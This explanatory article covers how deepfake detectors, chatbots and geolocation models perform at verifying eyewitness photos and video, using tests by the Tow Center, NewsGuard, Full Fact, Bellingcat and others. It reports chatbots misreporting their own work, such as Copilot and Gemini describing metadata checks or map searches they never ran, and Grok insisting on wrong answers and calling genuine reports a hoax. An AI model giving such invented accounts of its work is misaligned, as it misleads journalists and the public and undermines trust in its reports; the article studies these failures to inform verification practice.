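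If publicly calling a witness's genuine video fake is 19 times as bad as failing to expose a fake one, an editor should be more than 95% sure before making the accusation. At a desk where 5% of files are fake, this requires a likelihood ratio above 361, and the best of Yu and colleagues' 24 tools reached 38. Where half the files are fake, the ratio must be above 19, which is true of Gemini's flag but not B-Free's.

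When a file's chance of being fake is between 10% and 95%, the sensible decision is to abstain, which means neither clearing the file nor calling it fake, and to keep checking. With the example detector, an unflagged file at the first desk has about a 1% chance of being fake, so the editor can stop checking for AI and turn to the caption. A flagged file there has a 24% chance and needs more work. At the second desk, which has the most fakes, the chances are 19% for an unflagged file and 86% for a flagged one. Both are in the undecided range, so this detector can't settle any case there by itself.

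A stricter threshold can make a detector miss many more fakes. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine files in Deepfake-Eval-2024, BitMind's detector caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. A flag on a video then has a likelihood ratio of about 24, but the detector misses about three quarters of the fake videos.

Having a detector withhold low-confidence answers helps only if it is less confident when it is wrong. On the home videos, the detectors were nearly as confident when wrong as when right, so setting aside the low-confidence answers would have removed few mistakes. Biswas had more success with whole batches from one source. When a detector's confidence was unusually low across a batch, it was usually performing badly on that source. Setting aside such batches worked better than relying on confidence in individual frames when the detector was weak on the material,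 but worse when it was stronger. A news desk can't use the batch method on a single clip from an unknown account.

A tool can also fail to produce a result for technical reasons, and software sometimes hides the failure. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, built a system that combines five scores from three detectors. In an early version, a detector that couldn't open a file returned 0, which the system treated as "certainly real". After they changed it to record failures as missing data, the system reported a 99.85% probability of AI when four scores were missing and the fifth indicated "real". Three of the five scores came from versions of the same detector that prepared images in the same way, so they tended to go missing together. Singh and colleagues avoided these errors by having the system give a verdict only when at least two different kinds of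 detector had returned a score.

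## Chatbots asked whether a photo is real and where it came from

A forensic detector gives an editor a score, while a chatbot gives an explanation and will also try to answer questions a detector can't, such as where and when someone took a picture. On X, people ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, by tagging it in a public reply to a post. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Of the requests Grok answered, only 5% were about whether a picture or video was authentic. The real share is probably higher, because they selected requests using phrases such as "is this true", which left out people who asked "is this real".

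Most of Grok's answers were hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Answers that are hard to check can still be right. Wack and Warren cite an earlier study of 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). But that study covered posts of every kind, and chatbots have particular trouble with pictures.

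### Matching pixels or searching for a description

A reverse image search engine traces a picture by turning its colours, shapes and textures into a fingerprint and looking for matching fingerprints among the pictures it has indexed. If it finds a match, an editor can open the web page and see the same picture there, often with a caption and a credit.

Chatbots have mostly checked photos by describing them in words, running a text search for the description and refining the search based on the results, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). This method is weak because one description can fit many photos. Given a photo of a house in Morocco wrecked by the September 2023 earthquake, a ChatGPT model placed it in Ukraine in the first weeks of the Russian invasion. A news photo of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv fits the same description, since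 both photos show a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

This matters a lot for eyewitness media, because descriptions of different bombings or floods resemble one another much more than the pictures do. The pattern of the tiles or the shape of a crack distinguishes one ruined kitchen from another, but a short description leaves those details out.

An early mistake also affects everything after it. One of the test pictures was an Associated Press photo of people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Perplexity noticed a European number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, searched for matching floods, and eventually named the right city, date and photographer. Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy,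 then chose Italy because the other clues pointed to Europe.

Each of Grok's later steps was reasonable if the one before it was right. But a chatbot searching for floods in Venice has practically no chance of finding the date of a flood in Valencia or who photographed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets the place right 60% of the time, the date right 60% of the time when it has the place, and the photographer right 60% of the time when it has both. It will get all three right only about 22% of the time. The wrong answers will often include a date and a name too, so they will look as well researched as the right ones.

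### The Tow Center test

These examples come from a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published in August 2025. Its researchers gave ten photos by agency photojournalists to seven chatbots (Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT) and asked whether each photo was real, where and when it was taken, and who the source was. They counted an answer as correct only if it had the right location, date and photographer.

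The chatbots answered 14 of 280 queries (5%) fully correctly. GPT-5, the newest model, was right just over a quarter of the time. If each of the seven chatbots received 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six gave about three in total. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search, because it returned links to pages that contained the picture. This is probably a large part of why it did better.

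The chatbots gave more answers when their extended research modes were on, but not necessarily more correct ones. Without those modes, they were more likely to decline to answer or express doubt, which is better for a newsroom than a wrong answer.

The test was easy in that news organisations had published all ten photos widely, so a fact-checker could have traced them fairly quickly with a reverse image search. It was harsh in asking for the name of a professional photographer, which a desk checking a bystander's clip doesn't usually need. The chatbots did best on location, followed by date and then photographer.

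More worryingly, all seven chatbots called at least one real photo AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a thorough reverse search had found no copy at Reuters, AP or Getty, and that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press. The search result was wrong, but even a correct one would be poor evidence against eyewitness media, because a genuine new picture has no earlier copies. Sometimes a chatbot also called a downloaded photo AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse.

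When given a screenshot of a photo from an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot attributed the picture to John Smith and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Its answer described extracting the camera's metadata, running reverse searches on three engines, using a tool that analyses shadows and consulting US copyright records, but the screenshot contained no metadata.

An editor would not believe that answer, but she might well believe the same list of checks if it ended with a plausible city. A chatbot's account of what it did is generated text, like the rest of its answer, and may not match what the software ran. The editor should therefore count a search as done only if the answer links to a page where she can see the picture.

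Companies have since replaced the models in the Tow Center test. At least one newer model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, seems much less likely to reject real photos, since it flagged very few of them in Yu and colleagues' test. But chatbots still disagreed in September 2026, when people asked several of them about an altered photo from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence, and Grok repeatedly called it authentic. Copilot's answer is a clear improvement on John Smith, though we can't tell from one picture whether it usually answers this way.

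### Real pictures from Minab

Two chatbots made such mistakes while the attack on a girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, was still breaking news. Gemini placed an authentic photo of the cemetery in Minab in Turkey, and Grok placed it in Jakarta, Indonesia. Satellite imagery and other pictures of the site confirmed that the photo showed the cemetery in Minab.

Asking both chatbots would have shown a journalist that one of them was wrong, while asking only one would have given her a definite answer and no warning. The satellite comparison was better evidence because it tested whether the layout in the picture matched one particular place, whereas "graves in a cemetery" could describe a picture from nearly any town.

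Grok did no better with a video of the wrecked school. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, follows its answers over about a day. Grok first identified the video as footage of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. When a user asked for proof, it linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the clip. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the crowds, smoke, debris and a silver car "all match exactly". In replies to other users, it attributed the clip to a bombing at a girls' school in Kabul in May 2021. Its later replies stated that the footage was from Minab after all and matched "100%".

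The investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy had already matched the building to coordinates in Minab on 28 February, the day of the attack.

Grok's answers probably depended on what text was available online. In the first hours after the strike, most of the text about a ruined school and dead children described older attacks, so a search based on a description would lead to Peshawar or Kabul. By the time Grok gave the right answer, it was citing news outlets that had reported the strike. If this explanation is correct, such a chatbot is least reliable just after an event, when a news desk most needs help. Grok was also equally emphatic about all three places, so its tone didn't indicate which answer was right.

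When the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE and other outlets published a real image of the destruction, social media users called it fake, citing Grok's wrong answer that the image was old. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that RTVE's fact-checkers found Grok repeated this answer for hours and called the media reports a hoax, while accepting unsupported messages from disinformation accounts. The Spanish news agency EFE had the same problem with a video of the bombed school, which Grok called old footage from Kabul. A column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) complained that the wrong verdict kept circulating but the correction did not.

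### Fakes that chatbots passed as real

Chatbots also mistake AI-generated pictures for real photos. In 2025 Filipinos were looking for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker charged in a corruption scandal over flood-control projects. A picture that seemed to show him in Portugal drew more than a million views. When people asked AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, whether the picture was real, it said it was. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) report in *AI's blind spot* that AFP's fact-checkers then traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator.

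AFP found a similar failure with a picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Google's Gemini had generated the picture, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot classified it as genuine.

A company's chatbot is a separate system from its generator and has no record of what the generator has produced. It can recognise the generator's output reliably only if the company has connected it to a watermark detector. Gemini now has such a connection for Google's own content, but The Intercept found that it can report the detector's results inconsistently.

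Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested for NewsGuard whether three chatbots could identify AI-generated videos. The test used 20 videos from OpenAI's Sora, all illustrating false claims. NewsGuard used a free tool to remove the visible logo that Sora adds. The analysts uploaded each video to each chatbot and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which made 40 tests per chatbot. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. The Decoder reported that the versions were probably Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

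NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures. That seems unfair when a chatbot replies that it can't tell, but it made little difference because such replies were rare. In 2.5% of the tests, ChatGPT disclosed that it could not detect AI content, compared with 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok. Yet an OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated.

With the logo left in place, Gemini recognised every video and ChatGPT nearly all, but Grok still failed 30% of the tests. In one test, it described the clip as a report from "Sora News", which doesn't exist. Identifying a video by its logo is useful, but viewers can do that themselves.

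### Full Fact's trials

The longest-running of these tests on newer models began in February 2026. Shortly before publishing each fact-check, Full Fact's reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutrally worded question about the claim, and they asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 were about pictures or video. In 14 of those, at least one chatbot accepted an AI-generated or otherwise fake picture or clip as real, such as one of a Ryanair plane's broken window. In two more, ChatGPT mistook scenes from a video game and an Egyptian television series for real events. The other 11 involved genuine footage, for which the chatbots mostly gave the wrong place, date or event. Grok was involved in 23 of the 33 errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the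 trial, was involved in seven.

Some of the wrong answers, like Copilot's report, included specific details that made them look researched. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT wrongly said it matched footage of a residential building on a named street in Tel Aviv, first posted by an Israeli outlet on 26 October 2024.

Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain at Bushehr as real, although a watermark check would have shown that it was fake. Grok still said it was real after Full Fact published its fact-check. In several other cases, including the Ryanair picture, all the chatbots that had been wrong gave the right answer once the fact-check was online.

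OpenAI objected to the method, pointing out that Full Fact had used a developer connection rather than the ordinary ChatGPT app, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the picture or video files. The second objection is serious because a model that receives only a link may never see the picture, in which case the test measures how it handles the post's text. Google objected that the models were out of date, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks would have been online for Gemini to find. Full Fact also gives no total for the questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate.

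An earlier Full Fact investigation found that a chatbot can still repeat a false caption when it has pixel matching to draw on. Google Lens, a reverse image search that many fact-checkers use first, sometimes shows an AI-written summary above the results. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches using stills from misleading videos that the charity had already debunked. For at least ten clips, the summary failed to identify the footage as inauthentic or made some other false claim, and for four it repeated the false caption. One summary described a crowded beach, apparently in Goa, India, as Dover Beach in England. Two stills taken moments apart from the same video game clip produced different summaries, one about an air-defence gun and the other about a SpaceX rocket.

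Google told Full Fact that the fault lay in the visual search results, which include social media posts that combine the matching picture with false information. This is plausible, but it hardly excuses the summary. A widely shared miscaptioned picture will have hundreds of copies, nearly all with the wrong caption, and a summary of them will repeat it. A fact-checker would look past them for the one copy that is older than the event, but the summary appears above the links she needs and hides the need for that search.

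### What improves the answers

*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much web search helps. The researchers built a collection of claims from professional fact-checks, many with images or videos, and add 1,000 for each new quarter. Half of the claims are acceptable as presented. The rest have a false caption, a picture taken out of context or important facts missing. A model rates each claim from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact) and is scored by its average squared error. Perfect ratings give a score of 0, and rating a claim −1 instead of 1 gives an error of 4 for that claim.

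These are some of the results on claims from the first quarter of 2026:

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Error without search | Error with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.453 | 0.183 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.632 | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.701 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.636 | 0.388 |
| GPT-4o (older) | 45.3% | 59.6% | 0.826 | 0.841 |

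Search helped the newer models considerably, and the rules excluded any source published after the claim, so the models could not look up the fact-check. An error of 0.183 is about what a model would get if it completely reversed one verdict in 22 and rated the others perfectly. This is far better than the 5% in the Tow Center test, but the tasks are hardly comparable, because a random choice between intact and compromised would be right half the time, while a random guess would almost never name the right photographer.

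Many models leaned towards calling claims compromised. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.643 on the intact claims and 0.132 on the compromised ones, so it was much more likely to reject something true than to accept something false. Claude Opus 4.6 did not lean this way. Nearly all the models did worst on video. The models other than Gemini received five evenly spaced stills and a transcript of the speech instead of the video. In the 20-second clip of the port, the stills would be four or five seconds apart, so the streak and the flash could easily fall between them.

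Test scores can also be too high because models can answer from their training data. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked six models to fact-check claims from memory, then compared the evidence in each answer with that in the human-written article. The 901 claims dated from the last quarter of 2025, after the models' training data were supposed to end. Depending on the model and the measure, memory supplied much of the evidence for 17% to 29% of the claims, often because older facts could settle them. These remembered claims raised a model's macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores across the possible verdicts) by up to 11 points. All six models scored below 56% on claims that none of them could answer from memory. Claims about a wholly new event, such as an explosion at a port that night, belong in this harder group.

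A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong evidence. A 2026 competition for checking pictures with captions therefore gave credit for a verdict only if the evidence was good enough too. The winning system scored 0.5455 out of 1, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026). *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes one entrant, which searches for each picture with Google Lens as well as running a text search. It then gives the model a numbered list of pages, marked to show which ones contained a similar picture and when they were published. The model must give the number of the page that supports each of its answers, so an editor can check them quickly.

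The largest improvement comes from a study of written political claims, summarised in Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Researchers asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. Answering from memory, the models had macro F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search helped OpenAI's models more than Google's. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best system reached 0.90, up from 0.27.

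That is less impressive than it looks, since the summaries presumably often included an article about the claim being checked. The models were good at finding and applying an answer that a person had already worked out, which fits with the way some of Full Fact's chatbots corrected themselves after publication. This is still valuable to a newsroom because old fakes constantly come back, but it doesn't help with a picture that nobody has checked yet.

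Chatbots also seem to handle written propaganda better than pictures. NPR and NewsGuard asked them about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse, as they had in Full Fact's test of Lens.

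### Chatbots as a source of leads

The Tow Center's researchers did find chatbots useful for working out where a photo was taken. One of their photos showed police firing on protesters in Los Angeles in June 2025, with out-of-focus signs in the background. Most of the models could read the signs, which led them to the exact spot. A chatbot can also compare a photo's plants, road markings, building styles and scripts with those of a wide range of places at once, which no single conventional tool does.

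Asking a chatbot about visual clues is most useful when a reverse image search finds nothing, which is normal for a picture that a bystander has just posted. With no earlier copy to match, the verifier has to work from those clues. Foeke Postma, an investigator at Bellingcat, told Columbia Journalism Review that chatbots help him interpret details he might not catch at once. Newer models are considerably better at this, but in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) still consider people essential.

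The editor would do better to ask a chatbot for details she can check than to ask "Is this real?", because she has no good way of testing its verdict. She could ask what the blurred letters might spell, what language they are in, or which ports have silos of this shape beside a bend in a river. A wrong verdict could discredit a witness, but she can rule out a wrong lead in a few minutes with a map. If the chatbot reads a name on the pharmacy sign in the port clip, she can look up the pharmacy and compare the street with the video herself, without needing to know how the chatbot arrived at the name.

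## Finding where a picture was taken

Even with a lead such as the pharmacy's name in the port clip, the verifier has to show that the clip fits that street and not others. Software has become very good at suggesting places but is much worse at this kind of proof.

### Matching a picture to a map

To locate a picture manually, a verifier first lists the fixed features in it, such as buildings, kerbs, pylons, large trees and the outline of hills. She then narrows down the region using features that differ between countries, such as the script on signs or the shape of roadside posts, and searches satellite maps of that region for candidate sites. Finally, she compares each candidate with the picture, feature by feature, and checks that the features are in the right positions relative to one another.

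Someone locating a picture needs to match several features, because any one of them is common. Suppose 1,000 river ports have grain silos like those in the clip. A tenth have a sharp bend in the river beside the silos, a tenth have flats facing the silos, and a tenth have a pharmacy below the flats. If these features are unrelated, about one of the 1,000 ports will have all three by chance, so three matches leave a real risk of picking the wrong port. But features often occur together. Housing estates built to one plan share their kerbs, balconies and rows of shops, so matching all of these may prove little more than matching one. Matching the relative positions of objects helps more, since few places have the same objects in the same arrangement.

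The positions of objects in a picture also show where the camera was. If the edge of a silo just hides a chimney behind it, the camera was on the line through both on the map. A second pair of objects that line up gives a second line, and the camera was where the lines cross. In the port clip, that point should fall on a building with balconies facing the silos. The verifier can then compare it with what the witness told her about his floor and the direction his balcony faces.

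European public broadcasters located the bombed school in Minab in much this way, working together through Eurovision News Spotlight, a verification network of the EBU. Carlos Baraibar of the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat wrote that satellite imagery showed the school near two Revolutionary Guard buildings, which journalists could identify from signs in Farsi. Eyewitness videos then helped confirm the area.

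New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) describes the same search in more detail. The journalist, who has covered Iran for The Washington Post and The New York Times, ran reverse image searches on Google, Bing and Yandex and found that a video of the damaged school had first appeared on 28 February, the day of the attack. A source said that the school was next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base on Resalat Boulevard, which narrowed the search from a town to a street. After about half an hour searching along the boulevard in Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, the journalist found a building whose outline and large trees seemed to match. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had identified the exact spot by matching the trees, the building and the pattern of the kerb to a satellite image.

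Two other investigators, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, found the same coordinates. The journalist calls the three results independent and is more confident because they agree. That is fair, but the journalist had seen the Telegram match before finishing, so the results are a little less independent than that suggests. The fact-checking site Misbar (2026) published its own coordinates with the footage and the Google Earth view, so any reader can open the same spot and compare.

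Some of the evidence news outlets cited was much weaker than the rest. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported that murals and Persian letters on the school's walls confirmed the location, but many Iranian schools must have those. Signs at the entrance to the base are far more specific, naming a Seyed al-Shohada "educational and cultural corps" and a clinic linked to the Guards' navy. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) places a missile brigade with the same name next to the school, and a navy clinic behind a wall inside the brigade's compound.

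A single feature can be enough to rule a place out. Some accounts blamed the explosion on a failed Iranian rocket and shared a photo that supposedly showed the launch. The photo included snow-capped mountains, which are not visible from Minab, in southern Iran. It came from Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away.

### How software proposes a place

The oldest automated method is retrieval. In 2008 James Hays and Alexei Efros built a system that compared a new picture with about 6 million Flickr photos whose locations were known. It measured colours, textures and general layout, found the most similar photos and used their locations to estimate where the new picture was taken, according to Hays's lecture slides at Georgia Tech. Retrieval works well for famous landmarks, which thousands of people have photographed. For an ordinary road, the most similar photo may well be from another continent.

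Later systems divided the world into cells and trained a classifier to choose the cell where a photo was taken. The classifier needs plenty of training photos from each cell, so the cells have to be large where photos are scarce. If a cell is a square 100 km wide and the system gives its centre as the location, that estimate can still be 70 km from the camera even when the cell is correct.

Vision-language models, the chatbots that accept pictures, were trained on huge numbers of pictures with text about places, so they can reason from several clues at once even though they were not built for geolocation. Some can also search the web for details they detect in a picture.

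All three methods propose a place, and how much work this saves depends on how close that place is to the camera. A guess within 1 km leaves about 3 square kilometres to search, while a guess within 25 km leaves nearly 2,000. The usefulness of a guess also depends on what the newsroom already knows. Researchers often know the general area and need the precise spot, as the investigative group Bellingcat pointed out in a report on its 2023 chatbot test, republished by GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. A model that correctly answered "southern Iran" would not have helped anyone looking for the school.

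### Bellingcat's three rounds

Bellingcat ran 500 trials in June 2025, giving 25 of its staff's holiday photos to 20 models, with Google Lens for comparison. The photos came from every continent, and some showed no signs or recognisable buildings. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Lens and the rest did worse. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high performed best.

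In August, Bellingcat extended the comparison to 24 models. The group dropped five photos because it had since published them, leaving 20, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. It scored answers from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for a specific and correct identification such as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark. Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 was "a considerable downgrade" from o4-mini-high, even in its slower Thinking and Pro modes. For a photo of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had named the street, but GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country.

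One photo showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models recognised the country but picked Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen's wheel is on a pier, not among dunes, so a person comparing the positions of the objects would have ruled out that resort. GPT-5 chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

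Twenty holiday photos are too few to separate models with similar scores, and people tend to take holiday photos of notable sights. The scale was also generous for news work, since an answer could get 10 points for naming the right neighbourhood but not the street.

The third round, which Postma and Ramalho published in October 2026, was harder and stricter. They used 52 photos that had never been online and asked for a single pair of coordinates. They also added a logarithmic score to the usual one from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where Google Street View images were taken. The GeoGuessr score hardly distinguishes an error of 500 metres from one of 5 km. On Bellingcat's logarithmic scale, cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres raises the score as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

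Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the 52 photos within 25 km of where they were taken, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. The photos and scoring had changed since 2025, so these results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but Postma and Ramalho describe a marked improvement. None of the models came close to finding the exact spot every time.

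The testers were checking Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" at geolocating outdoor photos. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) is about military uses, and it compares the models with GeoGuessr players. That is a reasonable standard for proposing a place, but a verifier also has to prove the answer, which GeoGuessr doesn't require.

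Fact-checkers at a Chinese news site, The Paper, tried the same claim on ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, after removing the stored coordinates. As 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) reports, ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km, against 151 km for GeoGuessr's top division. Gemini's was 259 km and DeepSeek's 420 km. (This was the free version of Gemini, which ran on the older Gemini 3.)

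A median can hide very bad answers, though. ChatGPT placed six of the ten photos within 1 km, one more within 25 km, and the other three further out. GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao were usually less exact than ChatGPT but scored higher overall because their results were more consistent. Newsrooms need this consistency less than it might seem, because they have to check every answer anyway, and a tool that is either exact or badly wrong is quicker to check than one that is always 20 km out.

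### Scenes and regions that cause errors

The accuracy of the 2025 models varied widely with the kind of picture. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four collections of pictures. The table shows results for four of the models on three of the collections, along with how often each model named the right country, averaged over all four collections.

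| Model | Social-media-style photos within 1 km | Flickr photos within 1 km | Street-view images within 100 km | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 19.1% | 11.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 65.7% |

The drop from the first column to the third is even larger than the numbers suggest, because the third column allows a hundred times the distance. About 85% of the pictures in the social-media collection contain text, and around half are from the United States. The street-view images come from 225 countries and territories, including many rural roads with nothing to read. (All the results for the social-media photos are whole percentages, so the researchers probably used about 100 of them, and each figure could easily be off by several points.)

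Some models also often gave no usable answer. The o4-mini model, a version of which had won Bellingcat's June round, gave none for 61% of the pictures, largely because it refused to answer. GeoSeer's fast mode still refused to locate four of the 52 photos in Bellingcat's October test.

Error rates also vary by region. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models did better in North America and Western Europe and worse in regions with little training data, and that success depended largely on urban, street-level scenes and recognisable landmarks. When the clues are weak, a model is likely to fall back on the places it has seen most often. The chatbots that put the Minab cemetery in Turkey and Indonesia may have made this kind of error. These regional differences are a serious problem for eyewitness media, because many wars happen where few people post geotagged photos. Newer models have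 surely narrowed the gap, but tests that use Street View won't show by how much, since they leave out places where Google's cars have never been.

An editor can't easily guess which pictures a model will get wrong. Before their test, the fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 ranked the ten photos by difficulty. They thought the easiest would be a photo of a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a bus stop sign and a landmark in view. It came seventh in the tools' combined score, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools located a photo from Spain to within 1 km, although the fact-checkers had rated it medium difficulty.

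### Right answers with wrong reasons

Models usually explain their guesses, and an editor might hope to use the explanation as proof. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that would work. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, Radu Casapu, wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes from the game. Georgia Tech describes Casapu as working from the general to the particular. For one road, a white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, what looked like eucalyptus trees suggested northern Portugal or Galicia, and the flat, wide signposts ruled out Portugal.

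A language model then compared each point in a set of reasons with an expert's points and gave it a similarity score out of 100. The final score rises when reasons match the expert's and falls when reasons are missing or extra. The experts scored only 57 against one another because two people can recognise the same road by different details. This makes 57 a more realistic target than 100. To set a low baseline, Talreja and colleagues gave a language model the correct location but no picture and had it invent reasons, which scored 18.

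| | Right country | Score for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Radu Casapu | 97.3% | 57 (average of the three experts) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 24 |

GPT-4.1 gave the best reasons of any model but was well behind GPT-5 and Gemini at naming the country, so a good explanation isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer. Llama's reasons were hardly better than those invented without a picture. The automatic score for a single set of reasons is typically 12 points away from a human grader's, but the averages are over hundreds of sets. The experts also had a small advantage because they could sometimes use the game's compass.

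In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a road in Germany because of a roadside post that it described as the standard German design, but the road was in the Czech Republic. In another, it correctly placed a picture in Ukraine but invented part of a Ukrainian town's name on a blurred bus stop. It also reported that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, though it had no access to Google Maps. An editor who knew only that the country was right might have trusted the rest of the answer.

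Hays, who worked on the study, suspects that the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support it, some of it true and some made up. This would explain why the invented details so often fit the answer. The models also missed small details the experts used, such as yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama or a faint dashed line that marks Norwegian roads. The models may receive the picture at a reduced size, too small to show these details.

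Web search doesn't necessarily fix this. In a photo of a Chilean seafront, ChatGPT identified a pier, then found a 2023 government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. The decree is a useful lead because it shows that such a place exists, but it doesn't show that the pier in the photo is the one at Bahía Porvenir. 澎湃新闻's fact-checkers warn that if the first guess is wrong, further searching tends to accumulate material that supports it. They also found that models reported using map tools they probably hadn't used. When asked afterwards, ChatGPT replied that it had not really matched the terrain in Google Earth.

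### Comparing a picture with a map automatically

The final step of manual geolocation, comparing the picture with a map or satellite image, has been tested much less. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) made it a separate task. It paired each outdoor picture from published fact-checks with the true location and two plausible wrong ones. A model had to decide whether a candidate location was consistent with the picture, given the candidate as a place name, a map, a satellite image, or a map and satellite image together.

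Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the five models, had a macro F1 of 81% when given only the place's name, compared with about 49% for guessing. Its score fell to 74% when the map was added, 68% with the satellite image instead, and 66% with both. This is likely because it recognised many of the places from their names and could not compare the images the way a fact-checker does.

One example is a picture of a canal bridge in Belgium. The road layout under the Sart Canal Bridge matches the picture, while another candidate, the Ringvaart aqueduct, crosses a four-lane motorway that the picture doesn't show. People can see this in a few seconds from the right view. The models were given every location at the same zoom level, which sometimes hid the relevant detail, so part of the failure was due to the set-up. The test also had only 72 items, and all five models are now old.

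Newer tools try to include the comparison. Geo-Sleuth, an open-source program that 澎湃新闻 also tested, first uses metadata, readable text and reverse image search results to list candidate locations. It then infers what it can about the camera's position from the sun, skyline and roads, and separately compares the picture with satellite images and street-level panoramas. The language model receives only the few best candidates. The program outputs coordinates, an error radius and supporting images. Its median error of 0.63 km was slightly larger than ChatGPT's, but an editor can examine the supporting images and reject the result.

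### War damage, old imagery and missing context

A strike can destroy the landmark that identifies a street. Roads, kerbs and hills usually survive, which is why the kerb was useful in Minab, where part of the school had collapsed. When the damage is heavier, the verifier may need satellite images from before and after the strike. NPR (2026) published a 4 March image of the Minab compound in which half a dozen buildings besides the school had been hit. A photo taken among those buildings after the strike could look very different from an older view on Google Earth.

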